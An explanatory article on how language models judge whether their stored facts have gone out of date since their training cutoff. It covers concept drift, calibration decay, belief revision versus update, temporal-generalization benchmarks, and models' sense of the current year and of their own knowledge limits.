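# How language models judge their own claims when the world has changed since training

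## What does it mean for a model to judge a claim that may be out of date?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers fit the program's internal numbers, called weights, to a very large body of text. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. People keep using the model for months or years after that date, and as governments and company owners change, some of what it learned in training stops being true.

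A model's *built-in knowledge*, usually called "parametric knowledge" in research papers, is what it can answer from its weights alone, without documents or search. Its *context* is the text it receives with a request, including instructions, earlier conversation, and documents. *Retrieval* means fetching documents from a search engine or database and placing them in the context. It is the usual way to supply newer facts. *Self-evaluation* is a model's judgment of whether a claim it has made, or is about to make, is true. This judgment can take the form of a stated percentage, a refusal to answer, or a decision to search first.

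Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania until January 2023, when Josh Shapiro succeeded him. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2, an older Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, who governs the state in 2024. The model answered Wolf, which was correct as of its cutoff. A news report of Shapiro's inauguration, placed in the context, would have supplied the new name. Without such a report, the model would have to evaluate its own answer and flag "Wolf" as a name that may be out of date.

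### A claim has a date, even when nobody writes it down

A factual claim that can go out of date has three parts: an entity (Pennsylvania), a relation (head of government) and a time. Elbadry and colleagues give each pair of entity and relation a history of holders, with a start and end date for each. The right answer then depends on the date. For Pennsylvania, the answer is Wolf from January 2015 to January 2023, and Shapiro after that. The sentence "Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" leaves out the time, and readers fill in the day they read it.

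By this definition, a fact has *drifted* for a given model if the right answer on the day of the check differs from the right answer at the model's cutoff. The definition does not depend on what the model learned, so the governorship has drifted for Llama-2 whether or not the model learned Wolf's name. It also compares only those two dates. The US presidency passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden in 2021 and back to Trump in 2025, so it has not drifted for a model with a mid-2020 cutoff that is checked in 2026, even though "Trump" was the wrong answer for four years in between.

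### Four kinds of doubtful claim

An *outdated* answer was once true and has stopped being true, like "Wolf" in 2024. A model can give an outdated answer even when the change happened before its training cutoff. Llama-2 also said that Toshiba owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. That sale took place well before the model's cutoff, so the training data could have contained the newer answer.

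A *fabricated* answer was never true. Llama-2 named Bilić as the 2026 coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva. The coach was Jelavić, and no Bilić appears in the club's recorded history. Elbadry and colleagues caution that the record may be incomplete, so a name's absence from it does not prove that the model made the name up. An outdated answer was once true and can be corrected by searching for its successor, but a fabricated answer has no successor, so the search has to start from scratch.

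Some claims are *disputed*. In January 2019, Juan Guaidó declared himself interim president of Venezuela, and dozens of governments recognized him while others continued to recognize Nicolás Maduro. A function that returns one name per date cannot describe that situation. Elbadry and colleagues keep only the years when one person held the role throughout, which excludes disputed years and also every year with a mid-year handover. That is reasonable for a clean test, but it leaves out the periods when caution matters most.

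Finally, a claim may be *true only at a stated date*. "Wolf was governor in March 2021" will always be true, but if a model drops the date and changes the verb to the present tense, the result, "Wolf is governor," is false. The model can avoid this error without new information by keeping the date when it repeats the claim.

### Why the change is hard to notice

Statisticians who study prediction systems in changing conditions distinguish two kinds of change. Here, X is the input, a question, and Y is the right output. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses *virtual drift* for a change in which inputs arrive, P(X), and *real drift* or *concept drift* for a change in which output is right for a given input, P(Y | X). If a chatbot's users start writing in Portuguese, that is virtual drift, and anyone who reads the incoming questions can see it. "Who is the governor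 of Pennsylvania?" is an example of concept drift, because the right answer changed between December 2022 and December 2023 while the wording of the question stayed the same.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested automatic monitoring on artificial data streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through. A detector that monitored only the inputs caught a shift in the inputs within about 1,000 examples but missed every change in the rule linking inputs to right answers. Oda's own detector, which examines inputs and right answers together, caught every change without a false alarm. However, it needs the right answers, and when Oda supplied them 1,000 examples late, it detected the rule changes 1,000 examples later.

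These datasets were small and numerical, very different from conversation, but the same limit applies to chatbots. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that without right answers to compare against, a monitor can detect virtual drift, alone or mixed with a change in the rule, but never a change in the rule alone. Chatbots seldom receive right answers, since few users return a year later to report, for example, who became governor.

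The same limit applies inside the model, because its weights are frozen. If it gets the same question with the same context the day before the inauguration and the day after, every quantity computed from the weights and the input is identical, including the probabilities of the possible answers, the stated confidence and the internal activations. No method of self-evaluation that uses only these quantities can distinguish the two days. A date or a document in the context can help, together with any patterns in the training data about how long governors stay in office. From those, a model could in principle lower its confidence as time passes, at a rate that suits the kind of fact.

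### Calibration, and how it decays

*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which 70. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that "confidence" can be the probability the model assigns to its own words, a percentage it writes out, or its hedges and refusals. A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly calibrated by another.

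The usual summary figure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 22 (55%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

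Another measure, *AUROC*, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Adding 0.1 to every confidence would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

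A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, a degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions. Its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about who holds which office, 500 at 95% confidence and 500 at 60%, and is perfectly calibrated at its training cutoff. Some years later, 200 of the offices have changed hands. Assume that no wrong answer becomes right by luck, and that within each confidence group the changes affect right and wrong answers at the same rate.

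| Situation | Right, of the 500 at 95% | Right, of the 500 at 60% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the cutoff | 475 | 300 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 200 changes, spread evenly | 380 | 240 | 0.155 | 0.65 |
| 200 changes, all among the 95% answers | 285 | 300 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The model's answers and confidences are the same in every row. It goes from perfect calibration to serious overconfidence because some of the correct answers changed. In general, if a group of answers has confidence *p* and a share *c* of the facts behind them changes, accuracy falls to *p*(1 − *c*), which is *pc* below the model's confidence. For a given *c*, this gap is widest where confidence was highest.

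The bottom row is the worrying case because the changes fall on the facts the model is surest about, which makes the ranking slightly worse than chance. This is plausible in practice, since prominent offices get a lot of coverage, which favors high confidence, and some of them change hands often.

Statistical risk models in medicine have the same problem. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) cites several studies in which calibration got worse as patient populations, disease rates and clinical routines changed, and it argues for treating calibration error over time as a clinical risk in its own right. Those cases mix both kinds of drift, while the office example involves only concept drift.

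Language models often have no initial calibration figure from which to measure the decay. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Academic work on confidence can also leave out claims whose truth changes over time, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) expressly does.

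### Being wrong, and being overtaken

Suppose the model's context now contains the sentence "Josh Shapiro is the governor of Pennsylvania." The model's stored answer may have been wrong all along, or it may have been right until the governor changed. Formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies rational belief with logic and mathematics, has treated correcting a mistake and updating for a change as separate operations for more than thirty years.

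The theory of *belief revision* goes back to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is known as AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences, and gives rules for accepting a new sentence. The set must include the new sentence and stay consistent, and it should lose no more of the old sentences than necessary. If the new sentence contradicts nothing in the set, the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists as Vacuity requires only adding it and drawing the consequences.

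In 1991 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon objected that such rules work for new information about a static world but not for changes in the world. The book version of their paper, *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), uses the word *update* only for changes in the world and argues that the AGM rules need drastic modification to describe such changes.

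*Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which the two operations give different results. A basket holds either an apple or a banana, but not both. You then learn that there is no banana in it.

If this is news about the basket as it always was, you revise your beliefs. The news rules out one of the two possibilities, so you conclude that the basket holds an apple.

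Suppose you know that a basket holds either an apple or a banana, and you then learn that somebody has taken the banana, if there was one. Katsuno and Mendelzon's method for updating beliefs changes each possibility as little as needed to fit the news. If the basket held an apple, it still does, and if it held a banana, it is now empty. You can conclude only that the basket holds an apple or nothing.

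In both cases the new sentence is "there is no banana", which contradicts nothing you believed. By Vacuity, you should just add it to your beliefs and infer that there is an apple. Update rightly breaks that rule, because the old belief "an apple or a banana" described the basket at an earlier time.

In the governorship example, the choice between revising and updating affects other claims about Wolf. Someone who revises concludes that the stored answer was false, and then has reason to doubt claims that rested on it, such as that Wolf signed the state's 2021 budget. Someone who updates keeps those claims and changes only the ones that depend on who is governor now, such as who can veto a bill today. A model that treats an outdated answer as a plain mistake therefore risks losing correct claims about the past. If it instead treats a fabricated answer as merely outdated, it will wrongly conclude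 that the answer was once true.

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, Friedman and Halpern argue that much of the distinction between revision and update lies in the language. Revision requires sentences whose truth values stay fixed, even if the world changes. Adding a time to "the block is on the table", as in "at time 0 the block is on the table", fixes its truth value. When they replace every sentence in a system that obeys Katsuno and Mendelzon's update rules with a family of dated sentences, the result comes very close to satisfying the AGM rules for revision. The dated claims "Wolf, 2022" and "Shapiro, 2024" do not conflict, so nobody has to give up either.

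Including a date in a question also helps with drift. The right answer to "Who governed Pennsylvania in June 2024?" doesn't change over time. The input has changed instead, since a model with a 2022 cutoff has no training data from that period. A model that keeps track of dates can respond to the date in the question, whereas an undated question would give no sign that the right answer had changed.

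Friedman and Halpern also find that update relies on a strong assumption that surprising news is due to changes that happened as late as possible. This is a poor guide for a model two years past its cutoff, because a handover in today's news may have happened the week after the model's training data ended, and it may have had many consequences since.

Both theories in their standard form assume that the new sentence should be accepted, but later work relaxes this assumption. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) describes a robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can carry out only half of the instruction, and the paper's version of update accepts the half that could have happened. A model that reads a web page about a change of government needs something similar, because part of a report can be credible when the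 whole is not.

Ordinary training does not obviously produce any of these habits. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) observes that predicting the next word does not require a model to take in new information properly over time. It raises the same doubt about methods that write new facts into the weights using a procedure much like training.

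## How much do models lose on facts and events after their training data ends?

Researchers study how well models handle material from after their training period, an ability called *temporal generalization*. They date each test question, usually by the event it asks about or the document it comes from, and compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff.

Accuracy alone is not enough for this comparison because it counts wrong answers and refusals the same way. Suppose two models each get 20% of the post-cutoff questions right. One refuses 75% and gets 5% wrong, while the other never refuses and gets 80% wrong. The second model gives sixteen times as many false answers. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), real models' refusal rates after the cutoff ranged from 13% for Google's small Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

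The term comes from *Mind the Gap* (2021), by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues. At the time, developers usually shuffled a large collection of web pages and held some back for testing, so the test text came from the same years as the training text. Lazaridou and colleagues argued that text is a time series, and that a model trained on the earlier part should be tested on the later part. According to a summary of this early work in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), their models did worse on later text, and making them larger did not by itself fix the loss. However, in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021), Agarwal and Nenkova found that models did not deteriorate over time on some of the tasks they tried.

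In a controlled experiment reported in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small models from scratch, each on web text from a single year, and tested them on text from every year. They measured excess error, which is a model's prediction error on a test year's text minus the error of a model trained on that year. Without that subtraction, a year of unusually difficult text would look like a loss due to age. The excess error grew smoothly with the distance between the training and test years, and it was larger on text from after the training year than on text from before it.

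### Events from 2015 to 2025

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested question answering rather than text prediction. It asked nine models about events between 2015 and April 2025, taken from Wikipedia's yearly summary pages for 22 countries and for the world as a whole. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, wrote the questions from news articles cited on those pages. This produced 17,370 questions in English, plus 6,076 translations into local languages. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the answers, and agreed with a human marker on 88.5% of a sample of 200. When they disagreed, it was usually stricter.

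Six of the models had training cutoffs in 2023, including GPT-4o and Mistral-large, both in October. The cutoff was July 2024 for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, and August 2024 for Llama 4 Maverick. Accuracy stayed roughly level across 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022, then dropped notably for 2023–2025. Most of the models also refused to answer far more often for 2023–2025.

The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o is the best evidence that the cutoff caused much of this drop. GPT-4.1 led by 14 points on the full set but by only 2 points on events before 2023. About 41% of the questions are about 2023–2025, so if both leads are plain averages over questions, GPT-4.1 must have led by roughly 30 points on those years. Both models answered the same questions, so the gap can't be explained by recent events having harder questions. GPT-4.1 may also be better in other ways, but those improvements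 gave it little advantage on older events.

The overall drop is harder to interpret. The last period begins in January 2023, before several of the models' training cutoffs, so it mixes events those models could have read about with events they could not. The scoring also counted every refusal as wrong, so a model that rightly declined to answer scored no better than one that made something up.

Accuracy also depended on where an event happened. Even for events before 2023, accuracy was at least 20 points lower for nine countries than for the United States, and the widest gap was 40 points. Accuracy rose with a country's economic output (a rank correlation of 0.73). A model's cutoff is therefore a poor guide to whether it learned about a particular event, especially one in a poorer country.

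### Three losses in one figure

Almeida and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to write in the past tense and to avoid information that keeps changing. Their test therefore mainly measures loss on *events the model never saw*. A model has no outdated answer to give about an election held after its cutoff, so it can only refuse, guess or fabricate.

Models also lose accuracy on *facts that changed*, giving answers that used to be right, as Llama-2 did when asked about Pennsylvania's governor. In medicine, *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites a test in which eight models often gave superseded verdicts. Another loss comes from *weak coverage of the last months or years before the cutoff*, where the training data contains the newer answer but the model has not learned it well.

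The third loss can be surprisingly large. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) built a test from 7,167 facts that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. One question is who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. The answer is James Borrego for 2019 and Charles Lee for 2024. Most of the wrong options were right in other years, so the model has to connect the name with the year, not just with the team.

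Fabre and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on web pages collected from 2020 to 2024, shuffled in the usual way. Its accuracy peaked on questions about 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance on 2024, even though its training data included that year. They suggest that the model does better on older facts because successive web collections repeat them. A page written in 2018 can appear in every collection until 2024, while a page about a new coach can appear only in the most recent ones.

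Open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI showed the same decline. Larger models in a family scored higher overall, but their accuracy still fell for recent years. Some of these models had training cutoffs before 2024, so their scores for that year also reflect changes that were missing from their training data.

In an earlier study, *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) called better performance on older material *nostalgia bias* and better performance on newer material *neophilia bias*. For each of 30 models, they compared accuracy on questions from the last 20 months before release with accuracy in three earlier periods, going back 80 months. Nostalgia was the most common result and neophilia the rarest. Accuracy declined gradually for questions closer to the release date. However, they used the release date as the cutoff, and developers usually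 stop collecting data some time before release, so part of the measured nostalgia may come from months with no training data.

An evaluator can separate the three losses with a few changes to the usual design. Scoring the last year or two before the cutoff separately shows the effect of weak coverage. The evaluator should also score questions about single events separately from questions about changing facts. Elbadry and colleagues compared each wrong answer about a changing fact with the earlier right answers, which shows how many wrong answers were outdated and how many were never true.

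### When the question asks for a prediction

Some of the steepest published declines come from forecasting questions. Zhu and colleagues used questions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, such as what Joe Biden's approval rating would be on a certain day. This complicates the comparison, because the model had to predict the answer for days after its cutoff, while answers for earlier days might have been in its training data.

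On these questions, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 66% accuracy before its release to 43% in July and August 2024. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-2 fell from 31% to 15%. GPT-4 lost more percentage points, which fits Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models tend to decline faster, but it lost about a third of its accuracy while Phi-2 lost about half.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested models on 31,510 forecasting questions generated from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Average performance dropped over the period by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and by 11.33% on multiple choice. Retrieving recent articles raised accuracy, but performance still declined over time. These figures are a poor estimate of how many facts a model has missed, because even a perfectly informed model would get some predictions wrong.

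### The case against a general decline

Researchers often use a drop in performance at the training cutoff to detect *contamination*, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the training data. If a model does better on old programming problems than on new ones, it may have memorized the old ones. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) checked this reasoning in *Test of Time*, and their results complicate before-and-after comparisons.

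One study used mathematics and physics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from 1,098 of these papers into 1,643 questions, each with one definite answer that takes more than five steps to reach. Eight models, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025, answered them without web access. On average, accuracy was 2.19 points higher on questions from papers posted after a model's cutoff than on questions from earlier papers (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). In physics, all eight models scored higher on the questions from after their cutoffs.

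Zhang and colleagues then removed five important terms from the abstract of each of the same papers and had the models fill them in. Accuracy on these questions fell for papers published after the cutoff. They also ran the test on papers from RealMath, an earlier collection, and tried multiple-choice questions about events from Wikipedia, both in their original wording and as reworded by o4-mini.

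| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem questions written by o4-mini | 8 | +2.2 on average |
| Blanks in abstracts, 400 of the same papers | 3 | −0.7 to −2.3 |
| Blanks in abstracts, RealMath papers | 3 | −3.5 to −5.3 |
| Wikipedia events, original wording | 3 | −1.0 to −7.6 |
| Wikipedia events, reworded by o4-mini | 3 | +2.8 to −5.0 |

The declines on the 400 papers are small, and the RealMath test used different models, but the type of question clearly matters. It also mattered for programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear decline. The decline disappeared when o4-mini rewrote the problems without changing their solutions.

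A likely reason is that models remember exact wording. Zhang and colleagues studied 40 papers known to be in the training data of the open model OLMo 2. They ranked 10,000 documents using *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions that a model had written from the same papers.

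A drop in accuracy at the cutoff can therefore mean that the model had memorized the older test items, with no loss of skill on new ones. Steady accuracy across the cutoff doesn't show that the model knows about later events either. A capable model can answer a question about a theorem published in 2025 by reasoning, because the theorem was already true in 2023, but it can't work out the name of a governor elected after its cutoff. The theorem results are good evidence that mathematical skill lasts beyond the cutoff, but they are little evidence of how models do on facts that have changed.

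The Wikipedia results challenge event studies more directly. Rewording the questions cut GPT-4o-mini's fall in accuracy from 7.6 points to 5.0, and turned GPT-4's fall of 1.0 into a gain of 2.8. Some of the apparent loss on newer events may therefore arise because familiar wording helps models on older ones. Familiar wording can't explain all of the loss, since a model also wrote the questions in Almeida and colleagues' study, and accuracy still fell.

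Models may have done better on later theorem questions because those questions were easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results. All eight models answered the same questions, so a batch of easy ones would have raised all their scores together. But the significance test treats each model's result in each field as independent, which probably makes the improvement look more certain than it is.

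### Recent models

Differences in difficulty also complicate the newest evidence. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares nine models on puzzles written by people, and every model did worse on puzzles posted after its cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 66.7% to 60.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from 76.7% to 66.7%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 from 56.5% to 32.0%. But there were only 56 post-cutoff puzzles, and only the three largest drops, of 16 to 24 points, exceed twice their standard error. The weaker models may have memorized more of the old puzzles, or the new puzzles may be harder in ways that affect weaker models more, and the data are not enough to tell which.

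Accuracy can trend up or down even across years before the cutoff, so a simple average of those years is an unreliable baseline. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, on news questions from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on the later years. On a different task, predicting which papers a scientific article cites, both did worse over time. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models scored lower on French trivia about the 2000s to 2020s than on historical questions, though several larger models lost less. The recent questions leaned toward popular culture and news, which were among the models' weakest subjects anyway.

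### Training in date order

If shuffling the training text leaves recent facts underlearned, training on old text first and new text last may help. Fabre and colleagues did this with web pages from 2018 to 2025. Their model matched one trained on shuffled text on general tests. On questions about changing facts, it was most accurate for recent years, scoring 38.6% for 2024 and 32.4% for 2020. Guessing would score about 25%. The model learned well-known subjects much better than obscure ones. Its free-text answers about 2024 scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects and 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half.

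However, the model lost knowledge of older facts. Averaging the weights of the yearly versions lowered accuracy for every year. Mixing 2020 pages back into the last stage of training recovered a little of the older knowledge but lowered accuracy for 2021–2025.

To explain this forgetting, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on yearly records of 25,000 invented people, whose employers and cities changed over time. Models trained in date order went on to learn a new fact in 27% to 58% fewer steps than models trained on shuffled records. But they did poorly on earlier years, even when every record began with its year.

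This is because people seldom change jobs from one year to the next. When training records are in date order, nearby records about the same person nearly always give the same employer, so the model can predict the employer without using the year. Zhao and Zhu measure the benefit of using the year as the *conditional mutual information* MI(V; Y | I), or how much the year Y reveals about the value V once the person and attribute I are known. This quantity is close to zero within a short run of date-ordered records. In shuffled records, two employers for the same person can appear close together, and the model has to use the year to predict the right one.

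Dates in the training text can also reduce the training needed for later updates. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra and colleagues trained models on dated text and then updated them with newer text. The updated models performed about as well as models retrained from scratch, with 30 times fewer training steps and no loss of older knowledge. Without dates to separate new facts from old ones, training an ordinary model only on new text tends to overwrite the old facts. In the Pennsylvania case, such a model might learn that Shapiro is governor but lose the fact that Wolf was governor in 2021.

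## Do models know what year it is and where their knowledge stops?

To judge whether "Wolf is governor" may be out of date, a model has to compare today's date with the date its knowledge ends. It can only get today's date from the context. If the context gives no date, the best guess is some time after the training cutoff, since developers usually take months to release a model and people then use it for a year or more. A model that assumes it is still its cutoff year will usually guess too early and allow no time for the governor to have changed.

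A model's knowledge cutoff depends only on its training data, but the model has no list of what that data contained. It has to infer the cutoff from indirect signs in the text or rely on what its developer tells it.

### Two answers to "what year is it?"

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as the current one in two ways, one of which used verb tense. They gave each model the words "In 1960 there", and the same phrase for every other year from 1950 to 2050, and measured which verb was likely to come next. "Was" places the year in the past, while "will" places it in the future. They then found the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" were together more likely than "was" and "were", referred to here as the *tense-implied year*. These five verbs covered more than 90% of the probability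 on average in every model, so ignoring other continuations loses little.

They tested 13 *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The year implied by a model's verb tenses missed its training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about 10 months. An older method, which looks for the period whose documents a model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a cutoff of December 2023. Its verb tenses implied 2022, while the older method gave May 2019. Adding a month to the prompt cut the average error to nine months, although it put the present at January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

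The tense-implied year comes from the training text. People write about past years in the past tense, so the year at which the verbs stop being in the past tense is roughly when the text was written. The Allen Institute trained its OLMo 2 models on two successive collections of text, and the smaller model's tense-implied year moved from 2021 after the first to 2023 after the second. Counts of phrases such as "In 2022 there was" in the two collections moved in the same direction.

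In the other test, Van Adrichem and colleagues asked directly for the current year in ten ways and averaged the answers. Answers from the base version of OLMo2-1B averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model on example requests and responses, the model answered 2023 to all ten prompts.

To find out why, they repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223. Fine-tuning had made the model's answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined what that answer was.

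The two answers also seem to rely on different mechanisms. In OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the internal activations linked the year to the verb's tense. Copying its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another changed the tense to match the first year. A similar search found no consistent location for the answer to the direct question.

### Telling a model the date

Developers often put the date in the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, using a version of OLMo2-1B whose fine-tuning included a dated system prompt. The model stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7%.

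Most of those targets are far from any date on which people will use the model. The tense-implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched only 12 of the 351 targets, and it matched about six of them, including 2029. The 1.7% match rate is good evidence that a system prompt can't make this model use verb tenses that fit 1950 or 2200, but weaker evidence about a model in use two or three years after its cutoff.

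Results for other models varied widely. The declared year was correct for every target with both Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B, but the tense-implied year matched in only 1.1% of cases for the 9B model and 53.3% for the 27B. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the declared year was correct in 29.6% of cases and the tense-implied year matched in 25.6%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on examples with shifted years, and *weight editing*, which changes selected weights directly to give the model a new fact or association. They compared the methods on eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

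| Method, on versions of OLMo2-1B | Declared year | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | Exact for all 8 | Exact for 1 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Exact for 7, one year off for 1 | Exact for 1, within 3 years for 2 more |
| Weight edit aimed at the declared year | Exact for all 8 | Stayed at 2020–2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | Stayed at 2022–2023 | Within 6 years for all 8 |

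No method changed both. A model with this mismatch could correctly give the year as 2026 and still write about 2025 as if it were in the future.

### Where does a model's knowledge end?

A developer's published cutoff, the cutoff a model gives when asked, and the point when its answers get worse are often three different dates. *LLMLagBench* compares them using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. A typical question asks for the date the actor Adan Canto died. DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

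| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

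OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its training cutoff as September 2021, which was wrong by two years. Several other models, including one from Google, gave the same date, which is the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They may be repeating text written by or about GPT-3.5, which would be plentiful in later training data.

A model's stated cutoff can also have little to do with how it behaves. For the period before September 2023, gpt-oss-120b refused only 6% of the questions, although most of that period came after its stated cutoff. After its measured break, it still refused only 32%. Size made a difference within the Gemma 3 family, where the 27B model refused 46% after its last break and the 4B model refused 13%.

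Refusals also make the break harder to interpret. A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its training data covers them. The model's score then falls at the date where the refusals begin, though its knowledge may extend further.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell twice, from 1.25 out of 2 until February 2023 to 0.93 between then and December 2024, and to 0.05 afterward. Anthropic's published cutoff of January 2025 is a good guide to where the model's knowledge stops, but it doesn't show that coverage was already weaker for almost two years before that. *LLMLagBench* suggests that partial cutoffs like the one in February 2023 may come from separate phases of training.

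The dates give some reason to doubt this. A break in February 2023 also appears in models from Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere, AI21 and Moonshot. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same month. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text they all collect, would explain the coincidence more simply.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) test models on 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, covering financial news and market data from China and the United States. They look for the month in which a model's accuracy levels off after falling. To guard against changes in difficulty, they gave the same questions to four older models, whose accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

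For current models, that month is close to the cutoff their developers publish. Claude Haiku 5.5 leveled off in June 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in March 2026, the months their developers give. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both leveled off in June 2026, later than their published cutoffs of April 30 and February 16. The method marks the end of the decline, so its result should fall slightly after the published date.

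The decline can be long. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and leveled off eight months later. When it leveled off also depended on the subject, with March 2026 the date for questions about market movements and August 2026 the date for economic data and policy.

### Can a model tell which facts it knows?

A model might still recognize whether it knows a particular fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated US financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as the inflation rate in June 2023 or Intel's share price at the end of a given month. They first asked each model to choose the right value. In a separate request, they offered each value in two versions, one claiming to know the answer and one admitting to guessing.

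To avoid counting lucky guesses as knowledge, they scored accuracy on 1,340 of the facts. They left out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and adjusted the scoring of interest-rate decisions, where "unchanged" is usually correct. A model that guessed on the remaining facts would score about 27%.

GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of these facts but claimed to know only 38% of them. When it said it did not know, it still chose the right value 61% of the time. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the exact figure, $55.51, as a guess. The gap was widest for share prices, where it chose the right value for 59% but claimed to know only 5%.

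However, GPT-5 denied knowing any of the 231 scored facts from after its knowledge ended. DeepSeek-V3.2 denied knowing 96% of the facts from after its own endpoint, GPT-4o 97%, and Llama 3.3 70B 78%. The more capable models seldom claimed to know things they could not have read, and their main error was denying that they knew things they had learned.

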